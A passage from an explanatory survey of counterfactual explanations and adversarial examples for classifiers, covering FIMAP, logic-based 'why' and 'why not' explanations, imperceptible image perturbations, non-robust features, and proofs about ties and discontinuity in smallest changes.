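LIME took 214 seconds to produce 2,000 explanations, while FIMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and 0.0132 seconds to produce the same number. The FIMAP paper's introduction claims an advantage of "5 orders of magnitude" after accounting for constant overheads, but 214/0.0132 is about 16,000, which is four orders. That ratio also excludes training time, and with it included, FIMAP was four times as fast. At these rates, the methods break even at about 500 explanations, and FIMAP reaches the "order of magnitude" advantage claimed in the abstract at about 5,000. The index that Khouna, Ferry and Vidal built for tree ensembles also takes time to prepare in exchange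 for faster explanations, but its answers are exact.

### Digits and incomes

Next, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues trained a forest to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. FIMAP's surrogate agreed with the forest on 98.3% of the test images. The perturbations removed part of the left-hand strokes to turn an 8 into a 3, and partly filled the gaps to turn a 3 into an 8. These are sensible places to change, and both examples in the paper also changed the forest's label.

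However, the changes in these examples are larger than necessary to flip the surrogate's label. For the 8, the surrogate's probability of a 3 went from 1% to 100%, and for the 3, its probability of an 8 went from 0% to 89%. The smallest change would have raised each probability to just over 50%.

The Adult dataset, drawn from census records, is a harder test. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from three numerical features and five categorical ones. Here the surrogate agreed with the forest for only 88.2% of people, and g had a success rate of 85.3%. The 2021 paper gives three examples:

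| Person | Age | Years of education | Weekly hours | Category changed | Predicted income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 → 40.5 | 9 → 9 | 40 → 42.7 | Race: Black → White | Rises above $50,000 |
| 2 | 32 → 39.8 | 9 → 5 | 40 → 42 | Sex: female → male | Rises above $50,000 |
| 3 | 31 → 39.7 | 11 → 5.3 | 40 → 41.8 | Occupation: managerial → sales | Falls to $50,000 or less |

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues write that changing the first person's race was "sufficient to flip the classification". The example does not show this, because his age and hours changed too. The claim also conflicts with the perturbation being minimal, because if race alone were sufficient, changing only race would have been a smaller change that still flipped the label. Running the forest on a white man of 36 who works 40 hours and is otherwise the same would test the claim, but the paper reports no such run.

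Undoing any part of a smallest change leaves a smaller change, which cannot flip the label. You can therefore test a supposed smallest change by undoing its parts one at a time and rerunning the classifier. If the label ever stays flipped, the change was not the smallest.

The second and third people would be good candidates for this check. FIMAP raises both their ages to nearly 40, cuts their education to about five years and adds about two hours to their work week, even though one prediction has to rise and the other has to fall. The forest may combine features in a way that makes this possible, and Chapman-Rounds and colleagues suggest that correlations in the boundary caused the changes in education. The penalties may also be a cause. The researchers used η = 2.0 and λ = 0.1, and scaled the numerical features to a standard deviation of 1. By their formula, changing one category adds the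 same penalty as moving a numerical feature by 20 standard deviations, so the penalty on useless changes to the numerical features is too small to discourage g much from making them.

The penalties also affect which categories appear. In the 2019 version, a married executive became a widowed farm or fishery worker. For the 2021 examples, the researchers added a penalty for changing more than one category, and each example changes only one. The examples suggest that the forest may respond to race and sex, which would be worth investigating, but they cannot show how much either feature matters.

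### Sensitivity is not contribution

The features that change most can differ from those that contributed most, even if the search for the smallest change is perfect. For example, the linear score f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 is −3 at the input (2, 0.25), where the x₁ term contributes 6 points and the x₂ term contributes 1. The smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero is (0.36, 0.48), which changes x₂ more than x₁.

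Every input with a score of −3 has the same smallest perturbation, (0.36, 0.48), because the perturbation depends only on the weights and the distance to the boundary. The features' contributions can still differ between two such inputs. At (1, 1) the terms contribute 3 and 4, and at (0, 1.75) they contribute 0 and 7. The perturbation measures sensitivity, which is how much the score would respond to a change in each feature, and not contribution, which is how much each feature's actual value added to the score.

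The smallest perturbation can fail to show which features mattered even if we measure each feature's contribution against a normal value instead of by its raw term. Suppose the typical input is (4, 0.25), which has a score of 3. The input (2, 0.25) differs from it only in x₁, and this difference lowers the score by 6 points and changes the label. Relative to the typical input, x₂ contributed nothing, and SHAP in its usual form for linear scores would give x₁ a value of −6 and x₂ a value of 0. The smallest perturbation still changes x₂ more than x₁.

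Chapman-Rounds and colleagues support their claim by arguing that if all the features change equally, those with large contributions to the original classification will also have large effects on the new one. But the effects of an equal change depend on the features' weights, and a feature with a large weight contributes little if its value is near zero. Agreement with LIME does not support the claim either, because the weights of LIME's local linear model also measure sensitivity. For the refused loan applicant, the smallest change shows that a pound of debt counts for more than a pound of income, but her income may still have done more than her debt to cause the refusal.

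### Reasons and reversals in logic

One sense of "mattered" does have a firm link to label reversals, but it concerns sets of features, not weights. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines an explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees a label whatever the other features are, and from which no value can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A counterexample is a set of the same kind that guarantees a different label.

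Every explanation conflicts with every counterexample on at least one feature. If some pair did not conflict, a single input could contain both sets of values, and the classifier would have to give it two labels.

Their textbook example predicts whether a customer will wait for a table at a restaurant. Two explanations guarantee "yes":

- the restaurant has some customers but is not full, and the estimated wait is at most 60 minutes
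- it is the weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price band, and the estimated wait is at most 60 minutes

Negating one condition from each explanation produces a counterexample. Both explanations include the wait condition, so a wait of more than 60 minutes is a counterexample by itself. The other two are an empty or full restaurant when it is not the weekend, and an empty or full restaurant in the top price band. Any other combination includes the long wait and is therefore not minimal. Applying the same procedure to the three counterexamples gives back the two explanations.

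An adversarial example for a particular input takes the values that the nearest counterexample specifies and keeps the input's other values. Suppose a customer arrives on a weekday at an expensive restaurant that is partly full and has a ten-minute wait, so the prediction is "yes". Making the restaurant full would flip the prediction, and so would raising the wait above an hour. If distance is the number of features changed, these two changes tie for smallest.

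*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of the result for single inputs instead of whole classifiers. Here, a "why" explanation is a minimal set of features whose values in this input guarantee the label. A "why not" explanation is a minimal set of features that can reverse the label when only those features change. Each "why" set is a minimal set containing at least one feature from every "why not" set, and the reverse also holds. For the weekday customer, the only "why" set is {customers, wait}, and the "why not" sets are {customers} and {wait}. The overview *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes this result from the 2019 one, whose explanations need not match any particular input.

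This gives a limited version of what Chapman-Rounds and colleagues wanted. Because nothing in a "why" set is superfluous, each of its features must also appear in some "why not" set that contains no other feature from that "why" set. The same argument works in reverse, so the features that appear in some minimal reversal are exactly those that appear in some minimal sufficient reason. For the weekday customer, these are the number of customers and the wait. Price and the day of the week appear in neither kind of set.

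The result does not rank the features. At (2, 0.25), changing either x₁ or x₂ alone can flip the label if the change is large enough, so the only "why" set contains both. A smallest Euclidean change may also alter more features than are needed to flip the label, as it does here.

A test on handwritten digits shows how different the reasons for a label can look from the changes that reverse it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva trained a network to tell 5s from 6s, made every pixel black or white, and let only a patch of 20 pixels vary in an image of a 5. They found 20 explanations, each a single black pixel that guaranteed a 5 whatever the rest of the patch looked like. The only counterexample made all 20 pixels white. A user who saw only that counterexample might think the network needed the whole patch to recognize a 5, although one black pixel was enough.

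### How far away counts

The original definitions let the other features take any value, however remote. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, point out that adversarial examples have a distance limit, so the earlier theory did not fit well with the tools for finding them. They add a limit ε to both definitions and prove that the same relation holds within it.

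The limit can change the answer completely. For f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 at (2, 0.25), reversing the label takes a change of 1 in x₁ alone, 0.75 in x₂ alone, or 0.6 in Euclidean distance if both move. This gives three different results:

| Largest change allowed | Minimal sets that can reverse the label | Minimal sets that guarantee the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁} and {x₂} |
| 0.80 | {x₂} | {x₂} |
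| 1.10 | {x₁} and {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} |

With a limit of 0.80, only x₂ matters, but with the tighter or the looser limit, x₁ and x₂ have equal status, even though the classifier and the input are the same.

The limit also makes the sets easier to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva start with every feature fixed and free them one at a time. Each time, a tool searches for an adversarial example within the limit that changes only the free features. If it finds none, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the feature is fixed again and stays in the explanation. The procedure needs at most one search per feature, but the tool must be able to prove that no adversarial example exists. According to the paper, formal explanations had previously been feasible only for networks with a few tens of ReLU units.

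Larger networks can now be analysed, but the answers are weaker. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) worked with a digit network of roughly 230,000 ReLU units, where many of the searches run out of time. The standard procedure includes a feature in the explanation whenever its search times out, and for one digit the resulting explanation covered much of the image. Their version separates the pixels for which it found a change that flips the label from those for which the search was inconclusive. The first group was small and pointed to a recognisable change in the digit.

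*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids exact searches for most pixels. It calculates a cautious bound on how much a group of pixels could affect the result, and lets the group vary if the bound is low enough. Testing the pixels separately would not be safe, because two pixels that cannot change the label alone can change it together. The method produced formal explanations for a ResNet image network on small colour photographs. The pixels that stay fixed are sufficient for the label, but there may be more of them than necessary because the bounds are cautious. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies the same pair of definitions to concepts in an image instead of pixels, since a list of pixels is hard to interpret.

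### What has to stay the same

A "why not" set guarantees only that some change to its features will give the input a different label, and that change may fail if any other feature also changes. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* adds a list of the features that must keep their values for the change to work.

Its small example has three yes-or-no features, and the label is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ is 1. At (1, 0, 0) the label is 0, and setting either x₂ or x₃ to 1 flips it. The change to x₃ works whatever the other features are, but the change to x₂ works only if x₁ stays at 1, although x₃ may vary. A measure of distance doesn't capture this difference, because both changes alter one feature by the same amount.

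The paper tests its method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. For tree ensembles, the median explanation changed one feature. Wachter and colleagues' search changed a median of 16 on the same task, so a feature's presence in a computed perturbation is weak evidence that changing it was necessary to flip the label. But a median of seven features had to stay the same for tree ensembles, and 17 for small neural networks. An applicant who is told only which feature to change would not know that the result also depends on these others.

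## Why do the smallest changes to images look like noise, and do they still explain anything?

The formula that produces advice such as "earn more and owe less" for a refused applicant produces an almost unreadable result for a photograph. Suppose a network labels a picture "bird", and we search for the smallest change that removes this label. As Elliott and colleagues point out, the change extends beyond the bird and is too faint to see. When magnified, it looks like television static rather than an altered beak or wing.

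### How faint changes add up

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. Suppose a linear classifier gives each number a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001. Changing one number over its full range moves the score by 0.255 points. But raising every number with a positive weight by one level and lowering the others by one level, a change nobody would notice, raises the score by 150,528 × 0.001, or about 150 points.

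Random noise of the same strength moves the score far less. If a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.4 points. The smallest change looks like noise, but its signs match the classifier's weights at all 150,528 positions, so it moves the score almost 400 times as far as random noise does.

A change of 150 points is large if the colour values vary around their average by about 60 levels, with no relation to the weights. Scores are then typically around 0.001 × 60 × √150,528, or 23 points from the boundary. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for moving an input to the same distance on the other side of the boundary, which changes every number by twice the score divided by the sum of the weights' sizes. Here that is 46/150, or about a third of a level.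 Training would push real scores further from the boundary, but changing every number by one level would still flip any score less than 150 points away.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes that faint changes fool image networks because their small effects add up across many inputs. The total effect grows with the number of inputs, even if the largest change to any one input stays the same. The bank's classifier has only two features, so small changes can't add up to much, and each feature has to change by thousands of pounds to flip the label.

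The adding up of many small changes only partly explains adversarial examples in deep networks, however, because these networks are not linear. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) argues that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traces networks' outputs along straight lines through the input space. It found that the outputs bent more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one, and that the original and altered pictures lay on different linear pieces.

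Another cause, which Elliott and colleagues discuss, is that a well-chosen change can grow exponentially as it passes through the layers. If each of 19 layers multiplied the change by 1.5, it would end up more than 2,000 times as large (1.5¹⁹).

### An explanation or an attack?

Researchers disagree about whether a speckled photograph and a loan counterfactual are the same kind of thing, but the methods for finding them can be almost identical. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares methods designed to explain with methods designed to attack, assuming that the score is roughly linear near the input. If Wachter and colleagues' search uses a target score of exactly zero and squared Euclidean distance, its change points in the same direction as DeepFool's. The two changes differ slightly in length, but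 this difference disappears as the search gives less weight to distance.

For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues derive upper limits on how far apart the answers can be. The limits tighten as the input's score approaches the target score, and they held for every input tested in income, bail and credit data. On the income and bail data, they also ranked the features by how much each method changed them. For neural networks, the ranking from Wachter and colleagues' search had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.97 with the rankings from two gradient-based attacks. The correlation was 0.98 to 1.00 between an explanation method and an attack that both used a generative model of the data to keep to realistic inputs. Correlations between the methods that used a generative model and those that didn't were only 0.63 to 0.74. Whether a method kept to realistic inputs therefore mattered more than whether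 it was designed to explain or to attack. All these data were tabular, so the results don't show why the changes to photographs look like speckle.

Freiesleben distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by the result rather than the method. He imagines a classifier that is always right. It still has counterfactuals, since the nearest input to a handwritten 3 with another label might be a 9 that looks similar, but it has no adversarial examples. An adversarial example requires the classifier to be wrong about the altered input, while the classifier can be right or wrong about a counterfactual. He adds a second, less important difference, which is that a counterfactual has to be the closest input with another label, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close. Attackers may prefer a larger change because it is more likely to fool other networks too.

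By this test, the speckled bird's new label is a mistake, because people still see a bird. Freiesleben also suggests that searches on images so often end in mistakes because the training pictures cover a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and pictures of different classes lie far apart in it. The nearest input with another label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the network's labels are unreliable on such inputs.

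His test is harder to apply to loans. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, note that some classifiers describe the world while others decide an outcome. A picture shows a bird whatever the network's output, but the bank's decision determines who gets the loan. We could treat eventual repayment as the true label, but nobody knows whether an applicant would have repaid if their income had been £5,400 higher.

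Browne and Swift think that the difference between an explanation and an adversarial example is whether the altered features mean anything to people. An applicant knows what income and debt are, but the redness of one pixel is no reason to call something a building. Wachter and colleagues had suggested that the attacks used unsuitable distance measures, which spread the change over too many features. Browne and Swift answer with an experiment by Su and colleagues, who altered a single pixel and, in most cases, got the network to give at least one wrong label. That change is visible and could not involve fewer pixels, yet it explains nothing. They also deny that adversarial pictures are "impossible worlds", since some still fool networks after being printed and photographed.

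Freiesleben objects that attackers also use meaningful features, as when an applicant invents two pets, and that some methods produce readable counterfactuals for images without any higher-level concepts. These are good reasons not to define an attack by the meaning of its features. They are weaker objections to Browne and Swift's main claim that an explanation needs features its audience understands. Both can be right, because Freiesleben's test identifies classifier errors and Browne and Swift's identifies answers that a person can use, so the speckled bird counts as an error without being a usable answer.

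Browne and Swift suggest looking for meaning inside the network. If a hidden unit responded to hubcaps, the explanation could be that a picture labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" if that unit's output had been 0.87 instead of 0.32. They invented this example and acknowledge that few units have a clear meaning. Earlier researchers had found, for instance, a unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

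Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, avoid searching for such units by building a classifier that works through named concepts, which users can switch on and off. On a dataset of celebrity faces, their method flipped labels at least as often as the methods they compared it with and changed the images less. But the classifier is part of their image generator, so the method does not explain an existing network trained on pixels.

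### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the speckle contains patterns that really do predict the label. They use "feature" to mean any quantity computed from the picture, not just one pixel value. A feature is useful if it correlates with the true label, and robust if it remains useful after the most damaging small change. A non-robust feature helps classify ordinary pictures, but a faint change can make it indicate another class.

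In their main experiment, the researchers take a trained network and slightly alter each of its training pictures until the network gives the picture a randomly chosen label. They store the altered picture under that label, so a person might see a dog labelled "cat". They then train a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and test it on ordinary ones.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The new network labelled 62.0% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers. The new network still labelled 33.4% of the test pictures correctly. It could not have learned to recognise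 cats from the visible dogs, so the speckle must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

Other researchers have mostly accepted this result. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that groups who were initially sceptical later replicated and extended it. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) argues that it also holds for medical images.

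However, some speckle contains no such patterns. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed changes that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on pictures altered like this, accuracy was 11.3% in the random version and 7.8% in the harder one, about what guessing would achieve. They call such changes "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one trained network.

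To see how common these blind spots are, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points. They measured how much a change to a picture altered the copies' average output, then divided this by the typical difference in that output between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A value near 1 means the copies respond as if the picture had changed class, and a value near 0 means the change affects the original network but barely affects the copies.

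The blind spots were concentrated among the smallest changes. When no colour value could change by more than 1/255 of its range, 51.4% of the changes that flipped the label had a value below 0.05. The share fell to 32.3% at a limit of 3/255, 10.4% at 5/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. This is a problem for explaining a decision by the smallest change, because a slightly larger change would be more likely to involve a pattern that other networks also use.

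The 51.4% depends on the cut-off, though, and would be 23.1% at 0.01 and 64.3% at 0.10. A low value can also occur when a picture already lies close to the boundary, because a change based on a real pattern could then flip its label while barely moving the other networks' outputs.

Another check requires only the original network. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour shifts to the altered pictures, like those used in training. Ordinary adversarial pictures kept their false label 95.1% of the time, but pictures altered to exploit blind spots kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the correct label. An alteration explains little if its effect disappears when the picture moves by a few pixels.

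A pattern that other networks share can still be misleading. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered photographs on which networks trained to resist adversarial changes do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks on those images. It also describes a 2023 argument that these features are useful only to networks trained on labelled examples.

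The speckle can therefore be accurate even though nobody can interpret it. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, made it easier to interpret by computing a single change that pushes many different pictures towards the same label. Recognisable shapes from the target class appeared in this change, even for ordinary networks. These shapes show what the network associates with a class in general, but not why it labelled one particular picture as it did. The method also concentrates the change on regions that strongly activate the network's deeper layers, so the shapes partly reflect that design choice.

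### Making the change readable

Researchers can also look for a readable change to a single picture by adding a requirement to the search or by retraining the classifier. An added requirement can lengthen the smallest change but never shorten it, because it leaves fewer candidates to search. In the earlier linear example, f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, the smallest Euclidean change from (1, 1) is (0.36, 0.48), with a length of 0.60. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data, and we accept only realistic answers. The smallest change is then (0.43, 0.43), with a length of 0.61. The two features now change equally only because of the added requirement, since the classifier still gives x₂ more weight.

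Elliott and colleagues add a penalty for changes inside the network. They look for the altered picture x′ that minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ ‖C⁽ˡ⁾(x′) − C⁽ˡ⁾(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

M is the original label's score minus the highest score of any other label, so it becomes negative when the label flips. T is a negative target such as −2. C⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of layer l, and the sum runs over a chosen set of layers. The middle term penalizes changes that grow as they pass through the network, and the last term keeps the pixel changes small.

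They mapped how much each pixel had changed and tested the maps in four ways. For localisation, they drew a box around the largest highlighted region and checked whether it sufficiently overlapped the object. For deletion, they greyed out the most highlighted pixels first, which should make the classifier's response fall quickly. For insertion, they restored those pixels first to a blurred picture, which should make the response rise quickly. For the pointing test, they checked whether the most highlighted point lay on the object. The first three tests used a 19-layer network and ImageNet photographs, and the pointing test used a similar 16-layer network and another dataset.

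| Test | Better result | Without penalty | With penalty | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error | Lower | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Pointing, % correct | Higher | 81.2 | 85.1 | 88.0 |

The penalty helped in every test, although only the insertion score changed dramatically. A variant that also used the classifier's gradient reduced the localisation error to 0.41. Perhaps more surprisingly, even the unreadable changes made without the penalty contain decent information about where the object is. This ordinary adversarial speckle had a localisation error of 0.46, while ten established explanation methods ranged from 0.44 to 0.52.

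These results call for some caution. Elliott and colleagues chose the layers for the localisation test using the first 1,000 pictures, then included those pictures in the 2,000 on which they reported results. They also chose different layers for different tests, and the change became more compact as they penalised more layers, so the map depends partly on the penalty. The localisation and pointing tests also score a map higher for highlighting the object. If a network recognised butterflies by the flowers around them, an accurate map would highlight the flowers and score badly.

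The penalised changes were still invisible to people. Elliott and colleagues conclude that both explanations of adversarial examples are partly right, because many faint changes can still add up when the growth through the layers is blocked. They acknowledge that their penalty makes the change larger than necessary.

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of the search. During training, a program repeatedly alters the pictures in the most damaging way it can within some limit, and the network must learn to label the altered pictures correctly. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, this raised the average length of the change needed to alter patterns shared between networks from 0.38 to 1.61. The largest change to any one colour value rose from about 3 to about 13 levels out of 255. Akhtar and colleagues report that earlier work found visible features of the target class in the changes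 that fool such networks.

Retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%, which roughly doubled the error rate. The readable changes also explain the retrained network's decisions, so a hospital that uses an ordinary network learns little from them about its own. It could switch to the retrained network, but it would have to accept the extra errors.

Crawford and colleagues also tested a gentler training method, sharpness-aware minimisation, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. At the limit of 1/255, the share of successful changes with a value below 0.05 fell from 51.4% to 9.2%, but the average length needed to alter shared patterns stayed at 0.38. The method removed many of the blind spots without making the remaining changes easier to see.

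The most popular recent remedy keeps the altered picture plausible by using a generative model, which learns to produce realistic pictures. Elliott and colleagues considered this infeasible for ImageNet photographs when they developed their penalty. Diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise in many small steps, have since made it practical. *FiRe* (2026) describes two influential versions, DiME and ACE. DiME uses the classifier's gradient to guide the steps towards the target label. ACE starts from an adversarial change and uses the diffusion model to turn it into one that makes visual sense.

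These methods are slow but improving. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the edits on the regions that matter most for the decision. The paper reports that its method runs more than 30 times as fast as the baseline, with comparable or better results on five datasets.

The goal in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) is a change that is "semantically meaningful, perceptible yet minimal", which differs from the original goal of finding the smallest change. If an imperceptible change would also flip the label, the smallest perceptible one is not the smallest overall. The generator can also add details that the classifier doesn't use. For example, if it learned from photographs in which older people usually wear glasses, a search that makes a face look older might add glasses even if the classifier ignores them.

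A more serious problem arises when the classifier depends on something invisible. Suppose a hospital's network detects a disease partly from a faint pattern left by one type of scanner. The smallest change might remove that pattern, and a technician who compared the changes across many scans could notice the pattern. A generator that treats the pattern as noise would instead produce a convincing picture of healthier tissue, and the doctors would have no reason to suspect the scanner.

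## When does one input have several smallest changes?

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income (x₁) or savings (x₂) reaches a threshold, with each feature scaled so that its threshold is 1. The bank refuses an applicant at (0.5, 0.5). She can get the loan by raising either x₁ or x₂ by 0.5, and no smaller change works under either Euclidean or Manhattan distance. She has two smallest changes even though the classifier and the distance are fixed.

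Applicants close to her have only one smallest change each. An applicant at (0.51, 0.5) needs to raise x₁ by 0.49, and one at (0.5, 0.51) needs to raise x₂ by 0.49. The bank would tell the first to earn more and the second to save more, although they are almost identical. The first applicant's advice wouldn't get the second a loan, because adding 0.49 to her x₁ takes it only to 0.99. But she could get the loan by adding 0.50, which is only 2% more than her smallest change. An explanation that reports only the smallest change leaves out this option.

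### Where ties occur

There can also be infinitely many smallest changes. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) uses the score f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1, which is negative inside a circle of radius 1 and positive outside it. From the centre, the way out is equally short in every direction. From any other point inside the circle, the shortest way out is straight away from the centre. The smallest change is therefore 0.99 to the right from (0.01, 0) and 0.99 to the left from (−0.01, 0), although these points are only 0.02 apart. The recommended change jumps at the centre, whichever direction we choose there.

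Whether ties can occur depends on the shape of the target region, the set of inputs with the label the person wants. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and closed if it includes its own boundary. If the target region is closed and convex, every input has exactly one smallest Euclidean change. A nearest point exists because the region is closed. To see that there cannot be two, suppose two different points a and b in the region were both at the minimum distance D from the input x. Their midpoint m would also be in the region, because the region is convex. The points x, m and a would form a right-angled triangle whose longest side is D, so m would be closer to x than a is, and D would not be the minimum.

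The bank's approval region is not convex, since it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). The refusal region is convex, so an approved applicant has only one smallest change that leads to refusal. For example, an applicant at (1.2, 1.3) has to lose a little over 0.2 in x₁ and 0.3 in x₂, and no other change that leads to refusal is as small. Likewise, a point outside the circle has only one smallest change that moves it inside.

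Convexity also makes the smallest change stable. If the target region is closed and convex, two inputs that are 0.01 apart have smallest changes that differ by at most 0.01, by a standard result in geometry. These results depend on Euclidean distance, because under Manhattan distance even a straight boundary can produce ties, as it did for the bank that weighted income and debt equally.

Fokkema and colleagues point out that the converse also holds. If the target region is closed but not convex, some input has at least two nearest points in it. Linear classifiers have convex target regions, but few others do. Adding a single squared feature to a linear classifier can make the region non-convex, and the approval region of a decision tree is usually a collection of separate boxes, which is not convex.

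The squared feature in the earlier example, f = x₁² + x₂ − 2, makes the boundary curve. The point (0, 0.5) has two nearest boundary points, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), both 1.12 away. DeepFool finds neither, because the gradient at (0, 0.5) is (0, 1). It moves straight up between them and reaches the boundary at (0, 2), a distance of 1.5. This change is 34% longer than the smallest one, and it does not show that changing x₁ in either direction could have helped.

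### Why the rarity of ties is little comfort

Exact ties are rare in the sense that an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of producing one. Fokkema and colleagues cite a 1945 result by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which shows that for any closed region, the inputs with more than one nearest point in it have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume. In the loan example, these inputs all lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, which has no area.

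The distance D(x) from x to the target region can't change by more than the distance x moves, and every function with this property has a gradient at almost every point. D falls fastest in the direction of a nearest point, so if x had two nearest points, D would fall fastest in two different directions. That is impossible where D has a gradient, so almost every x has only one nearest point.

Many people can still be affected despite this result. Fokkema and colleagues argue that everyone near a tie has a neighbour who receives very different advice, and that in extreme cases everyone is near a tie. Suppose the refused applicants are spread evenly over the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1). None of them would be exactly on the diagonal, but for 9% of them the second-best change would be at most 10% longer than the smallest.

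Even exact ties are common if the data are rounded. If the bank records both features to one decimal place, ten of the 100 possible combinations below the thresholds are ties. Rounding can also hide which of the two changes is smaller for a given person.

### No single answer can always vary smoothly

Fokkema and colleagues prove that, in general, reporting something other than the smallest change does not avoid the jumps. They consider any method that gives each input x a list of weights φ(x), one for each feature. A counterfactual gives such a list, with the size of each feature's change as its weight.

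They define two requirements. The first is recourse sensitivity, which means that φ(x) must point towards some input that the person can reach, meaning one within a distance δ, and that would benefit them by at least τ. The weights can have any length and point in any useful direction, and if no useful change is within reach, φ(x) can be anything. The smallest change always meets this requirement. The second requirement is robustness, which here means that φ is continuous, so small enough changes in x produce only small changes in the weights.

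The theorem applies to any goal that depends only on the model's scores before and after the change, as long as the goal is achievable and not already met. For every such goal, there is a continuous model f for which no φ meets both requirements.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the proof with the score f(x) = x² and a person who wants to raise it by at least τ. Let τ = 2 and δ = 2:

- Moving left by 2 changes the score by (x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x, which is at least 2 if x ≤ 0.5. A shorter move left never works where this one fails, so moving left is useful only for x ≤ 0.5.
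- By symmetry, moving right is useful only for x ≥ −0.5.
- At x = −1, φ must therefore be negative, and at x = 1 it must be positive.
- If φ is continuous, it has to pass through zero somewhere between them.
- But everyone between −1 and 1 has a useful move, so φ is never allowed to be zero there.

The last two steps contradict each other, so no continuous φ works. The smallest change avoids the contradiction because it is not continuous at zero, where it switches from a move of 1.41 to the left to a move of 1.41 to the right. The full proof replaces x² with a function that is flat in the middle and flat at a different level on both sides, and places it along a line in a space with more features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different result, about feature rankings when several models disagree. The result here needs only one model.

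A method whose explanations change continuously with the input must sometimes fail to give useful advice. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the model's slope over many randomly shifted copies of the input. For f(x) = x², this average is 2x, which is continuous but equals zero at x = 0. A person at x = 0 could raise the score by moving in either direction, but might infer from the zero that neither would help.

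Fokkema and colleagues found the same failure in several established methods. They tested them on a simple check that accepts a profile picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, the gradient-based methods and the standard version of LIME gave every pixel a weight of zero. SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative weight, and another version of LIME gave them all the same large positive one. Darkening the background would have got the picture accepted, but making every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount leaves the contrast unchanged.

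When the two requirements conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would keep the useful advice and accept the jumps. They also suggest reporting a set of answers, or describing the input with features that make the model linear. For f(x) = x², the feature could be z = x², and the advice would always be to raise z by 2. This advice never jumps, but it leaves the person to decide whether to increase or decrease x.

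The theorem doesn't show that jumps are common or that they do much harm. Both neighbours in the loan example receive correct advice, and each could follow it without knowing about the other. Harm comes when someone infers from the advice that only income matters, or when two applicants compare their letters and reasonably suspect that the bank treated them differently.

### A proof that assumes a unique answer

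Some feature attributions also depend on there being only one smallest change. EVA, introduced by Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) in *Don't Lie to Me!*, measures how important a group of pixels is by how much harder it becomes to change the label when those pixels have to stay as they are. It starts with the adversarial overlap, the largest lead that any other label can gain over the current one through changes of size at most ε:

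AO(B) = max over δ in B and c′ ≠ c of [f_c′(x + δ) − f_c(x + δ)]

Here B is the set of allowed changes, c is the current label and c′ is any other label. If the overlap is negative, no allowed change can flip the label. The importance of a group u is the drop in the overlap when u is frozen:

EVA(u) = AO(B) − AO(B without changes to u)

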